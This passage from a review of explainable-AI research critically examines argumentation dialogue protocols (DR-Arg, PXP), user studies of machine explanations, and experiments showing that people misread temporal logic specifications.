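In move 7, the explainee takes a from the explainer's first argument and uses it against f, which the explainer's case for d depends on. The explainer does not answer. Both parties then declare that they understand, and the dialogue ends.

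Taken literally, the rules would not let the dialogue end here, because both parties still have moves available. The explainee could query a or b, and the explainer could answer the last objection by asserting f, which is in its base and contradicts the objection's conclusion. The example evidently omits these moves for brevity. But repeating f would not have addressed the explainee's reason for doubting it.

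### The two theorems

Theorem 1 states that every dialogue terminates. As in Arioua and Croitoru's system, this is because the knowledge bases are finite and neither party may repeat a move. A party always has a legal move on its turn, because "understand" becomes legal exactly when the party has no other moves left.

Theorem 2 states that every terminated dialogue is successful. Success means that KB<sub>E</sub> entails every decision or statement the explainee queried, once it has been updated with arguments from the explainer's commitment store. Adding an argument with premises Γ gives the new base

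(KB<sub>E</sub> ∪ Γ) \ M,

where M is a minimal set of the explainee's old statements whose removal keeps the result consistent. The update takes the explainer's most recent argument first and works backwards until the base entails all the queried statements. If something has to go, it is always one of the explainee's original statements.

In the proof, KB<sub>R</sub> entails the decision, so the explainer has an argument for the decision and presents it. The update adds the argument's premises to KB<sub>E</sub> and removes whatever contradicts them. An argument's premises entail its claim by definition, so the updated KB<sub>E</sub> entails the decision.

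In the example, the explainer's argument in move 2 is therefore enough to make KB<sub>E</sub> entail c. The later moves add d to the list of things to be understood, but the proof for c doesn't use them. The theorem would still hold if the explainee had raised no objections, or if the explainer had answered none of them. The dialogue itself doesn't change KB<sub>E</sub>. Vasileiou and colleagues adopt the update from earlier work on model reconciliation and assume that the explainee carries it out.

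### The fate of the last objection

The paper works through the update in three steps:

| Step | Added to KB<sub>E</sub> | Removed from KB<sub>E</sub> |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | f, f→d | g∧a→¬f |
| 2 | d, d→¬e | e |
| 3 | a, b, a∧b→c | nothing |

The first step removes g∧a→¬f, the rule behind the explainee's last objection. The definition does not yet require this, because a is not in the base and the rule conflicts with nothing. The conflict arises in step 3, when a is added. Then g, a, f and the rule cannot all be true, and because the update keeps the explainer's statements, it must remove either g or the rule. Either removal leaves the explainee unable to make the objection, so the update settles it in the explainer's favour even though the explainer never answered it.

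Suppose a system refuses Maria a parking permit. She objects that it gave one to her next-door neighbour and that it treats everyone on her side of the street alike. The system has no answer, and Maria has nothing more to say. In the theorem, the dialogue succeeds because one of her two statements disappears from her knowledge base. A real person would probably still believe both statements and be more puzzled than before.

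Vasileiou and colleagues anticipate the objection that this forces the explainee to agree. They answer that KB<sub>E</sub> represents what the explainee thinks the explainer knows, so explainees have "no qualms adopting information" from the explainer's knowledge base. Maria can record that the system puts her in zone 5 and still believe the system is wrong.

This is a good reply to that complaint, and it also makes deleting the rule more reasonable. If g∧a→¬f is a belief the explainee wrongly attributed to the explainer, deleting it makes the explainee's picture of the explainer more accurate. But nobody tells the explainee that the attribution was wrong. The explainee can infer from the dialogue that an explainer who holds both a and f must reject either g or the rule, but cannot tell which. In the paper's example, the explainee still attributes g to the explainer at the end, although the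 explainer's base does not contain it. The theorem also requires people to take in each premise, notice which of their earlier ideas it contradicts and drop those ideas. The reply leaves open whether real people do this, and only evidence about people could establish it.

### A score for shared statements

To approximate understanding, Vasileiou and colleagues measure how similar the two knowledge bases are:

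Σ = w · 2|KB<sub>E</sub> ∩ KB<sub>R</sub>| / (|KB<sub>E</sub>| + |KB<sub>R</sub>|) + (1 − w) · 2|B<sub>E</sub> ∩ B<sub>R</sub>| / (|B<sub>E</sub>| + |B<sub>R</sub>|)

The first fraction compares the statements in the two bases. The second compares B<sub>E</sub> and B<sub>R</sub>, the simple facts (single letters or their negations) that each base entails. Each fraction ranges from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical sets). The weight w is 0.5 in the paper.

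At the start of the example, the two knowledge bases have nothing in common, so Σ is 0. After the three updates, KB<sub>E</sub> has nine statements, including all seven of the explainer's, so the first fraction is 14/16. It entails seven simple facts, including all six of the explainer's, so the second fraction is 12/13, and the average of the two is 0.90.

The paper compares this with a single-shot explanation, which adds a, b and a∧b→c and removes e. The paper reports a score of 0.50 for it, but the formula gives about 0.56, which is still much lower than the dialogue's score. The printed figure does not seem to account for ¬e, which the updated base entails because it contains both c and e→¬c.

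By the paper's definition of success, however, the single-shot explanation also succeeds with c, because the updated base entails it. The dialogue scores higher because it passed on more statements. The explainer's three arguments contain its entire knowledge base, so sending the whole base in one message, with the same statements removed, would also score 0.90. Because the update incorporates everything the explainer says, the measure mostly reflects how much the explainer said. Vasileiou and colleagues postulate that understanding tends to rise with similarity, but they did not check the measure against their participants' quiz scores.

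They also ran the dialogue between two programs with randomly generated knowledge bases. The bases came in 16 sizes, from 200 to 800,000 statements, and at four levels of conflict, with five runs of each combination. Larger bases and more conflict generally led to longer dialogues and more updates. In the largest and most conflicted case, a dialogue averaged 556 moves and took 863 seconds to compute. Similarity rose by 67.6 per cent, compared with 37.8 per cent for a single-shot explanation.

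Vasileiou and colleagues write that the dialogue "consistently outperformed" the single-shot method. The dialogue did better in 62 of the 64 combinations, and the single-shot method did better in the other two. The experiment shows that a computer can run such dialogues on very large bases, though few people would sit through 556 moves. It provides no evidence that people perform the update, because the program performs it by design.

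### Roomie is disconnected

For the user study, Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people through Prolific, a website for finding paid research participants, and 97 finished. All were proficient in English and had at least an undergraduate education. They read a story about Roomie, a new cleaning robot that shows up as disconnected on its owner's phone. The internet cable is secure, the app's status line shows "connected", and a light is flashing next to the internet port.

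Everyone began by asking Roomie why it was disconnected. In the single-shot group, 49 people received one explanation, which a program had computed assuming they knew what the story had told them. The other 48 used the dialogue, where they chose from four preset questions that served as counterarguments and could stop whenever they liked. Both groups then took a quiz of four multiple-choice questions, with a bonus for correct answers, and rated their satisfaction.

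| | Single-shot | Dialogue, all | Dialogue, one question | Dialogue, several questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 49 | 48 | 11 | 37 |
| Quiz score (out of 4) | 0.30 | 2.60 | 1.18 | 3.02 |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.94 | 3.57 | 3.09 | 3.74 |

The differences between the single-shot and dialogue groups were statistically significant, and the gap between 2.60 and 0.30 is very large. The single-shot group's 0.30 is also worse than chance. Each quiz question had four options, so someone who guessed every answer would score 1.0 on average. The group gave only about 15 correct answers out of 196, where guessing would have produced about 49, so something led these participants to the wrong answers.

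The story is a likely cause. The correct answers were that Roomie had a hardware lock, an expired licence and a low battery, and that the app was outdated. The story mentions none of these and points towards some of the wrong options. For example, according to the story, the flashing light suggests the port is in use, and "Internet port was in use" is one of the wrong answers to the question about the light. A participant who had not been told about the battery would sensibly choose that answer.

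The two groups therefore may not have received the same information. The single-shot method looks for a small correction that explains one decision, why Roomie is disconnected, while the quiz also covers the battery light and the app. People in the dialogue group could get a new fact with each question. If the single-shot group had learned all four facts, it is unlikely to have averaged only 0.30. Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the group scored low partly because it could not ask follow-up questions. They would have needed a third group that read all of Roomie's answers as one text to test whether the exchange of arguments helps people understand. Xu and colleagues' comparison of dialogues with proof trees also lacks such a group.

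Vasileiou and colleagues also conclude that deeper interaction improves understanding, because people who asked several questions scored 3.02 and people who asked one scored 1.18. But participants chose how many questions to ask. Those who asked more may have been more curious, more careful or keener on the bonus, and they also saw more of the answers. The claim that even a single question helps is based on 11 people who scored close to chance.

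These 11 people also depart from the listener model, because they stopped after one preset question, while the protocol lets an explainee finish only when no question or objection is left. The rest depart from it too, because they picked ready-made objections, while explainees in the theory build their own. Even participants who asked several questions got about a quarter of the quiz answers wrong. The scores cannot separate people who never reached an answer from people who read it but did not take it in, and only the second kind of failure would count against the assumed update.

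The paper describes its evaluation as "in the wild", in quotation marks. The phrase covers both the experiment with random formulas and this online study, which was a controlled setting where the researchers fixed the story, the facts, the questions and the quiz. No participant owned the robot, had to get it working, or expressed an objection in their own words.

### Later work, with and without language models

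Two of the DR-Arg researchers later studied how much people's views shift during a dialogue. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) presents a system, Persona, in which a listener can believe an argument to a degree. Persona assigns probabilities to possible worlds, each of which makes every statement either true or false. When someone hears an argument and gives it probability p, the worlds in which its premises hold receive a total probability of p, and the other worlds share 1 − p. DR-Arg's update roughly corresponds to setting p to 1 for everything the explainer says. People tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so Persona estimates p from a person's stated confidence using a curve fitted to that person.

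Tang and colleagues tested Persona with 184 participants, who discussed with an AI assistant whether an invented venue would suit a company event. In each round, participants rated their confidence in the assistant's argument, chose one of three preset counterarguments and ranked four views of the venue. Persona predicted their later rankings better than two earlier methods did. It also beat a simpler version without the fitted curve in rounds two to four, but not in round five. DR-Arg's listener model has not been tested against data from people. However, the study measured how well Persona modelled the participants, not what they understood. Persona also modelled people's own views of the venue, whereas KB<sub>E</sub> represents their picture of the explainer.

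An unanswered objection may also mean that the explainer is wrong, but DR-Arg cannot correct the explainer because it updates only the explainee's base. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that allows corrections in both directions. A wheelchair-mounted robot arm uses a language model to compare a user's question with the robot's records and explain the mismatch. If the robot says it cannot open a drawer because the drawer is already open, the user can reply that it is closed, and the system changes its record.

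On 40 test cases, each run three times, the explanations were correct every time when the problem was an object missing from the robot's records, and 79 per cent of the time when an action's precondition was unmet. Some of the errors came from unclear names, such as "ikea_bagganas", the product name of a kitchen cabinet, which the language model sometimes took for an IKEA bag. A glossary of such terms raised accuracy on the unmet preconditions from 79 to 92 per cent. Besch and colleagues have not yet run a user study.

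Language models also let people ask questions in their own words. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) had 131 people plan a family's afternoon that was too short for every activity. A formal program worked out which activities conflicted. One group asked it preset questions, while the other could type anything, and language models translated the questions and answers. The translation was right for 91 of the 100 questions checked.

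Plans scored 20.8 out of a possible 27 points with free questions and 20.5 with preset ones, which was not a statistically significant difference, but people rated the free version as more helpful. Users in an earlier pilot often struggled to think of questions, so Fouilhé and colleagues added suggestions, which made up 62 per cent of the questions the free group asked. Half of the conversations ended after one question and answer, so these users were unlike DR-Arg's explainee, who raises every available question and objection. People in the free group who asked more questions tended to make better plans, but, as with Roomie, they chose how much to ask.

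In *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making*, Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), three of whom worked on DR-Arg, propose combining such dialogues with language models. The language model would generate the arguments, and a formal solver would determine which ones stand. If a doctor added that a patient cannot tolerate the recommended drug, the solver would recalculate and might withdraw the recommendation. Unlike in DR-Arg, an objection could therefore change the system's conclusion.

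The proofs would not carry over unchanged, because Theorem 1 relies on finite knowledge bases and a language model can keep producing new arguments. The 2026 paper lists when to end a dialogue as an open problem. The paper contains no user study. It notes that current benchmarks test isolated tasks, such as extracting arguments from text, and calls for tests of whether people can find and correct a system's mistakes over several turns, and whether doing so takes longer than working alone.

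## A protocol that reads intelligibility from message labels

*A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a protocol called PXP, which evaluates a dialogue by its messages alone, whereas DR-Arg evaluates it by what the explainee's knowledge base contains afterwards. Each message carries a label, such as "ratify" or "refute", and the pattern of labels determines whether the exchange counts as intelligible. The person and the machine can each predict, explain, object or revise its position, so an exchange can be intelligible to one of them, both or neither.

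### Michie's human window

The protocol builds on ideas of the AI researcher Donald Michie. In 1982, he described a "human window" of comprehension, set by the limits of what a human brain can compute and store. A machine's reasoning can be correct and still fall outside this window. In 1988, he divided machine learning systems into three classes:

- A weak system uses data to improve its own predictions.
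- A strong system also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols.
- An ultra-strong system also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review of AI systems for research, observes that the ultra-strong criterion "turns explanation into an empirical question". Applying it requires measuring how people perform with and without the explanation.

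Michie considered only communication from machine to human. Baskar and colleagues cover both directions with six axioms, three for each. By the machine-to-human axioms, a machine's explanation is intelligible to a person if any of these holds:

- the person ratifies it (confirmation);
- the person refutes it (refutability);
- it improves the person's performance (performance).

The other three axioms swap the roles. All six give only sufficient conditions, so an explanation may be intelligible even if none applies.

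Only the performance axiom requires the person to be able to do something new. The confirmation axiom requires only that the person say they understand, as in Arioua and Croitoru's system, where an acknowledgement empties the store of things not understood. The refutability axiom assumes that people must understand an explanation before they can refute it. That is plausible for a precise objection but much less so for a bare "no".

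### What the four labels compare

A PXP session concerns a single case. Each party has a hypothesis, its current way of judging such cases, from which it derives a prediction and an explanation. When a message arrives, the recipient checks whether the sender's prediction matches its own and whether the two explanations agree. The results determine the label of the reply:

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
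|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | ratify | refute or revise |
| Predictions do not match | refute or revise | reject |

Where the table allows two labels, the recipient first tries to learn from the message. If its new hypothesis yields a prediction and an explanation that both fit the sender's, it replies "revise". If not, it replies "refute". Two other labels, "init" and "term", open and close the session.

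A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject". It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both parties. Baskar and colleagues also adapt Michie's terms, calling a system strongly intelligible for a person if every session with it is one-way intelligible for that person. It is ultra-strongly intelligible if the person also sends "revise" at least once. This requires only a change of mind, whereas Michie's ultra-strong class required a measured improvement.

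The "reject" label causes difficulty in the situations where people tend to want explanations. Suppose the parking system predicts that Maria will be refused a permit because she lives in zone 5, while Maria expects to get one because she thinks she lives in zone 4. She understands the explanation but disagrees with both the outcome and the reason, so she sends "reject". She would send the same label if the system had printed random symbols. A single "reject" also rules out one-way intelligibility for her, even if she is later persuaded.

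### A helpful machine and a lucky one

Baskar and colleagues illustrate the definitions with imagined machines. A helpful machine, for example, sends a prediction and an explanation that lead the person to change their hypothesis. The person replies "revise", the machine replies "ratify", and the person ends the session. The session is two-way intelligible, and the paper treats it as a machine teaching a human.

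A machine makes the right prediction by chance but sends a gibberish explanation. The person refutes it, supplies a correct explanation and ends the session. The person has sent neither "ratify" nor "revise", and the machine has sent only its opening message, so the session is intelligible to neither. This result is sensible, since a test of the prediction alone would have missed the bad explanation.

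In a longer version, the lucky machine keeps replying "revise" with nonsense explanations, and the person keeps refuting them. The paper counts this session as intelligible to the machine but not to the person. However, the formal rules allow "revise" only when the machine's new prediction and explanation both fit the person's. If the two parties share a standard of agreement, the person can then only ratify or end the session. The longer version therefore requires parties with different standards, and the paper's definition of intelligibility excludes such parties.

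### Bounded length and correctness

The paper calls parties compatible if they reach the same verdict whenever they compare the same two predictions or the same two explanations. If Maria and the system are compatible and the system treats "wrong zone" and "zone 5" as the same reason, Maria must too.

When the parties are compatible, a session can loop only if they keep ratifying, refuting or rejecting each other's messages. A modified protocol, PXP(k), allows each kind of repeated step at most k times, and Baskar and colleagues prove that every session between compatible parties then has bounded length. Counting the permitted steps gives at most 3k + 5 messages, including the opening and closing ones. Baskar and colleagues cannot guarantee a bound when the parties are not compatible.

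The correctness result connects the labels to the axioms. If a session is one-way intelligible for the person, then the condition of at least one machine-to-human axiom holds. The proof needs two assumptions about the person, which the paper calls actuation constraints:

- If the predictions match and the explanations agree, the person ratifies the machine's explanation.
- If the person moves from disagreement to full agreement with the machine, the person's performance improves.

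In an intelligible session, the person sends a "ratify" or a "revise" message. Under the first assumption, a "ratify" satisfies the confirmation axiom, and under the second, a "revise" satisfies the performance axiom.

The second assumption is strong, because it fails whenever a wrong machine persuades someone who was right. Baskar and colleagues also show that two compatible parties who reach consensus will both be right if matching is transitive and one of them already has the true answer from an infallible source. People who consult an AI system usually have no such source.

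The correctness result doesn't use the refutability axiom, because refutations don't count toward intelligibility as it is defined. A footnote explains why with the example of an agent that receives a mathematical proof, refutes it and ends the session. The label alone doesn't show whether the agent understood the proof and disputes a step or couldn't follow it.

This caution is justified, but the same doubt applies to "ratify". A person who trusts the machine may ratify a proof they could not follow. The formal listener cannot do this because it always has its own explanation to compare with the machine's, whereas a layperson often has none.

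### Thirty X-rays and 950 rules

The paper applies the labels to an earlier study of a system for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Neural networks estimated the probability of features such as air-space opacification, and a decision tree used these estimates to make a prediction. The explanation listed the conditions along the tree's path. A senior radiologist judged the predictions and explanations for 30 test images, and Baskar and colleagues converted the verdicts into labels:

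| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 ratify |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 refute |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 refute, 2 reject |

The radiologist thus ratified 17 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2. Only the 17 ratified cases are one-way intelligible for the radiologist. None is two-way intelligible, because the system could not respond to the verdicts.

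These labels mainly record whether an expert approved of the output. In one example, the system ruled out Covid-19 partly because it gave air-space opacification a low probability. The radiologist replied that the explanation omitted opacification in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid-19. The radiologist therefore understood the explanation well enough to identify what was missing. The paper first presents the example as intelligible under the refutability axiom, but its later definition excludes refutations like this one.

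The conversion also departs from the protocol's table. In three cases, the radiologist found the explanation incomplete and the prediction wrong. Under the table, disagreeing with both should produce "reject", but the paper assigns "refute" to every incomplete explanation. This does not change the total of 17 intelligible cases.

PEIRS, another of the paper's cases, offers better evidence of comprehension. This system from the early 1990s helped pathologists interpret chemical pathology reports. It showed the sequence of rules behind each conclusion, and when a pathologist disagreed and supplied a correction, it changed or added a rule. In about 120 working days, a pathologist with no programming background expanded the system from roughly 200 rules to 950. It interpreted around 500 reports a day, and its conclusion and explanation were both right about 92 per cent of the time.

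A pathologist who could not read the rules would have struggled to produce corrections that worked so well. The refutations in PEIRS are therefore better evidence of comprehension than the ratifications, although under the definition, the person gets credit only for ratifying the revised result. This evidence comes from an expert who maintained the rules every day, so it may not apply to patients or other occasional users.

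Baskar and colleagues use measured performance to judge intelligibility for machines. In their recoding of a drug-design study, chemists' background knowledge counts as intelligible to a neural network if it improves the network's predictions, which it did on 71 of 73 datasets for one type of network and 63 for another. The X-ray study did not measure whether the explanations improved the radiologist's diagnoses.

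### Versions with a language model

The 2023 paper contains no implementation of PXP. *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, presented at a 2025 workshop of the NeurIPS machine learning conference, provides one. In this implementation, a language model generates predictions and explanations, and a human expert judges them. A database of answers can stand in for the expert. Runs with a database are easy to repeat, but they can only test whether the model's output comes to match the stored answers, because a database cannot understand an explanation.

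The labels are still hard to interpret when the expert is human. If the expert ratifies the model's first answer and ends the session, the session counts as one-way intelligible for the expert. But an expert who already knew the answer would also be expected to agree immediately. Ultra-strong intelligibility would require the expert to send "revise" at least once, so a series of ratifications is no evidence that the model taught the expert anything.

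Whether a session counts as intelligible also depends on when the rules allow a rejection. *Engineering Systems for Data Analysis Using Interactive Structured Inductive Programming* (Surana, Srinivasan and Bain, 2025) describes a variant of the protocol for writing data-analysis software with a language model. If the person rejects a proposal before a set number of messages, the program changes the label to "refute" and the session continues. A session that would have failed at once can then end in ratification, so delaying "reject" can raise the number of intelligible sessions even if nobody understands the first proposal any better. The delay is also useful in practice, because a first proposal that is wrong in every respect may be easy to repair.

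The meaning of "revise" also depends on the rules. The correctness result assumes that a revision improves performance. In the variant by Surana and colleagues, the machine sends "revise" whenever it changes its program or its explanation, with no check that the change is an improvement. A machine can therefore send "revise" after making its program worse, so the correctness result no longer links the label to the performance axiom.

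The same variant bars the person from sending "revise", so no session can be ultra-strong for the human. The restriction makes sense for a tool in which an engineer approves code. Surana and colleagues tested the tool on two published scientific collaborations, in astrophysics and biochemistry. It produced better-performing systems and higher-quality code than low-code and no-code alternatives, and development was at least about ten times faster. The study did not test whether users understood the code they had ratified.

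The workshop paper dates from 2025, and current language models are considerably more capable. A newer model might need fewer corrections and produce immediate agreement more often, so more sessions might count as intelligible. But this increase could come entirely from better predictions.

### Explanations that help and explanations that harm

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, test Michie's ultra-strong criterion directly. They compare people who study examples together with a machine's explanation and people who study examples alone. The effect of the explanation is

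E<sub>ex</sub> = C<sub>ex</sub> − C,

where C<sub>ex</sub> is the mean accuracy on new cases of the people who had the explanation and C is the mean accuracy of those who did not. An explanation is beneficial if E<sub>ex</sub> is above zero and harmful if it is below zero. Participants don't have to say whether they understood or agreed.

The researchers first ran three trials with noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect, which they attributed partly to adults already knowing the game. They then disguised it as the Island Game. Nine territories lie on three islands, each territory holds one or more resources, and a player wins by controlling a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The moves and winning lines are equivalent to those of noughts and crosses, but few players are likely to notice.

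A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two is to make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three places in a winning line and the third is free. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the original 15. During training, everyone saw the correct answers, but only one group also saw the learned rules as text and pictures.

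The main analysis covered 58 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, with 29 in each group. The researchers had selected them from 90 participants because their initial scores were close to average. The results depended on how far ahead the player had to think:

| Positions winnable in | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
| One move | No significant difference |
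| Two moves | Better performance (p = 0.028) |
| Three moves | Worse performance (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with a "cognitive window", which makes Michie's idea more precise by setting two limits. An explanation does not help if applying the rule takes at least as much mental effort as solving the problem directly, as in the one-move positions. It does harm if the rule belongs to a space of possible rules that is too large for people to search. For rules with n clauses, the size of this space is

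m<sup>n</sup> p<sup>(1+j)n</sup>,

where m is the number of rule templates, p the number of basic concepts and j the maximum number of conditions in a clause. The Island Game has m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so the formula gives 2<sup>5n</sup>. That is 1,024 for two clauses, about a million for four and about 34 billion for the seven clauses of the three-move rule.

The evidence for the second limit is not fully independent of the harm it is used to explain, because both come from the same experiment. The researchers used participants' written descriptions to estimate that the Mechanical Turk participants could manage two clauses and a student sample four. An independent test would need a new experiment with the limit fixed in advance. The student sample was also very small, with seven people in one group and two in the other, and showed no clear effect.

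The harmful result is still relevant to PXP because a participant could read the three-move rule, find it convincing, send "ratify" or "revise", and then play worse than before. The rule was a correct winning strategy, so false information did not cause the harm. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned only part of the rule. In the formal protocol, "revise" requires the listener's explanation to agree with the machine's, and someone who had learned only part of the rule would not meet that requirement. But a real participant chooses the label, and may wrongly believe that they have understood the whole rule.

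### A newer test of ultra-strong learning

Language models can now write such explanations without hand-made templates. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from them. Participants had to find a faulty gate in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. A good first test rules out about half of the possible faults, whatever its result. Participants learned this strategy on circuits and then also had to apply it to blocked water pipes and to finding a number in an ordered list.

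A logic-based program learned the strategy, two coding models interpreted the resulting code, and a reasoning model turned the interpretations into plain English. Three language models, including two that had written some of the explanations, then scored them. They scored the new explanations higher than the hand-made templates from earlier experiments. The researchers checked the highest-scoring explanations and found that some contained a critical error because they ignored the circuit's structure. The researchers selected correct explanations for the trial.

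The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the language models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. In the planned analysis, the groups did not differ significantly in any of the three domains (p = 0.32 for circuits, 0.85 for water pipes and 0.41 for lists). The generated explanations therefore did not meet Michie's ultra-strong criterion, although the judges had scored them highly.

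The results for the short explanations differed in an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first trial. In the circuit task, those who read the experts' versions did better than those who learned alone or read the generated versions. Ai and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations were too long for the task, a fault that the judges' criteria did not penalise. They had not planned this comparison, and splitting the sample several ways makes chance findings more likely.

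The explanations in the trial came from DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both now well behind the best models. Newer models may write shorter and better explanations, and repeating the experiment could show whether people learn more from them. Higher scores from language-model judges could not show this, because high scores in this trial were not associated with better learning.

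## Temporal logic formulas checked by human readers

In robotics, the explicit symbols that Michie required of a strong machine learning system are often formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for describing how things change over time. Engineers can prove that a system obeys such a formula, which is then called its specification. Many researchers also treat the formula as an explanation, because its exact meaning should let people check what the system will do. The proof contains no listener model, but using the formula as an explanation assumes that readers can work out what it permits.

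In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called temporal logic specifications interpretable. Three cited supporting research from the social sciences, but none had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors. Siu and colleagues therefore ran an experiment.

### Reading a formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes an endless sequence of moments. It adds four main operators to ordinary logic:

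| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| G(x) | x holds now and at every later moment |
| F(x) | x holds now or at some later moment |
| X(x) | x holds at the next moment |
| x U y | y holds now or at some later moment, and x holds at every moment before that |

Two formulas could describe Maria's dealings with the parking office:

- G(apply → F(answer)). Whenever Maria applies, she gets an answer then or later.
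- ¬permit U paid. Maria has no permit until she pays. The formula also guarantees that she will pay at some point, which the English sentence does not.

Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measurements and time limits. If time is measured in days, G(apply → F<sub>[0,14]</sub>(answer)) means every application gets an answer within 14 days.

A model checker is a program that examines every possible behaviour of a mathematical model of a system. It either proves that every behaviour satisfies a formula or produces a behaviour that does not. If it proves the first formula above, every application in the model eventually gets an answer. The office could still refuse everyone or take 40 years to reply, and the real office might not match the model.

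This kind of proof, which engineers call verification, shows that a system meets its specification. Validation means checking whether the specification captures what people want, which requires someone to understand the formula. This is hard because a temporal formula covers everything the system may ever do, whereas a logically sufficient feature set guarantees a single output of a classifier.

A formula that Siu and colleagues quote from the literature shows the difficulty. In words, if z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then the speed v<sub>y</sub> must be at least 3.31 from time 473 to 490. Otherwise, y must drop below 10.54 at some time between 473 and 491. Each clause is readable, but picturing all the movements the whole formula allows is much harder.

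### A game of capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults, some from a pool of public volunteers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and others from research groups in formal methods, the field that develops such specifications and proofs. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers lowered some participants' self-ratings after reading their explanations, because a few had mistaken everyday arithmetic for formal logic.

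The task used capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins by reaching a flag and bringing it home while avoiding red agents, which never move. Participants learned the rules and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each then judged 30 cases drawn from a set of 60. A case showed a starting position and an STL specification for blue's plans, and participants chose one of three answers:

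- The specification is valid, so every plan that satisfies it wins.
- It is invalid because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid because some plan that satisfies it loses.

A valid specification therefore had to keep blue safe and make it finish the task. The specifications were short, with 17 to 49 symbols, and appeared as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants earned extra money for correct answers.

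On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 cases correctly, or 45 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33 per cent. The standard error of the mean is about 2.6 points, so the group did better than guessing. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

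Participants did not do significantly better with the English text or the trees than with the raw formulas, although they tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore cannot fully explain the difficulty. Longer or more deeply nested specifications were not significantly harder either, though the range of lengths and depths was narrow.

### The bias towards "valid"

Participants gave far more right answers than wrong ones when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias, a tendency to approve a specification whether or not it is valid. They suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped there, instead of checking whether every plan would win.

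Wrongly approving a specification is the worse error in safety checking, because the check is meant to catch specifications that permit accidents. A reader who approves everything catches none of them but still scores 50 per cent in this experiment, so overall accuracy can hide the most important failure. Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from an earlier study of LTL, in which trained participants judged whether single sequences of events satisfied a formula. Those participants did better overall, but most of the comparable groups had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

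Familiarity with formal methods modestly predicted accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.28. Education was also a significant predictor in the main analysis (p = 0.014), though its simple correlation with accuracy was not significant (p = 0.079). Participants with this familiarity were very confident, and about equally so when right and when wrong. Among the others, confidence was only slightly higher for correct answers. Even an expert colleague's assurance that a specification looks fine is therefore weak evidence.

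Siu and colleagues do not extend the 45 per cent figure to real robot operators, who would know their system and face different stakes. Formal methods experts also rarely check specifications by hand in this way. On the other hand, the test was simpler than real use, since the opponents stood still and the specifications were, as Siu told MIT News (2023), "much shorter than anything you'd encounter in any real system".

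### A light that comes on once

The data Siu and colleagues reanalysed came from *Little Tricky Logic*, in which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. They surveyed students on a logic course in three different years, along with 29 researchers who already knew LTL. A first round with 90 students produced a list of likely misconceptions. Later rounds tested these by asking people to translate short formulas into English and English into formulas, and to judge whether a sequence satisfied a formula.

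| Group | Wrong English readings | Wrong formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

One task was to write a formula for "The red light is on in exactly one state, but not necessarily the first", where a state is a moment in the sequence. A common wrong answer was

F(red ∧ X(G(¬red))).

It is tempting to read this as "at some point the red light comes on, and after that it is never on again", with the first flash in mind. But F can pick out any moment, including the last flash. Consider this sequence:

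| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | off | on | off | on | off |

At moment 4 the light is on, and it is off from then on, so the formula is true even though the light came on twice. A correct version is

¬red U (red ∧ X(G(¬red))).

Here the light must stay off until its last flash. The sequence fails because the light is on at moment 2, before its last flash at moment 4. Two formal methods researchers made this mistake, as did twelve students in one round and three in another.

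Readers can also misread "until". In a 2026 talk, *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues), the speaker contrasted saying that a robot's motor is on until it reaches its destination with saying that a robot won't leave the dock until its battery is full. People expect the motor to stop on arrival, but nobody expects the robot to leave the dock the moment it is charged. The formula x U y never requires x to stop, so readers who apply the first sense of "until" wrongly believe the formula guarantees that it will.

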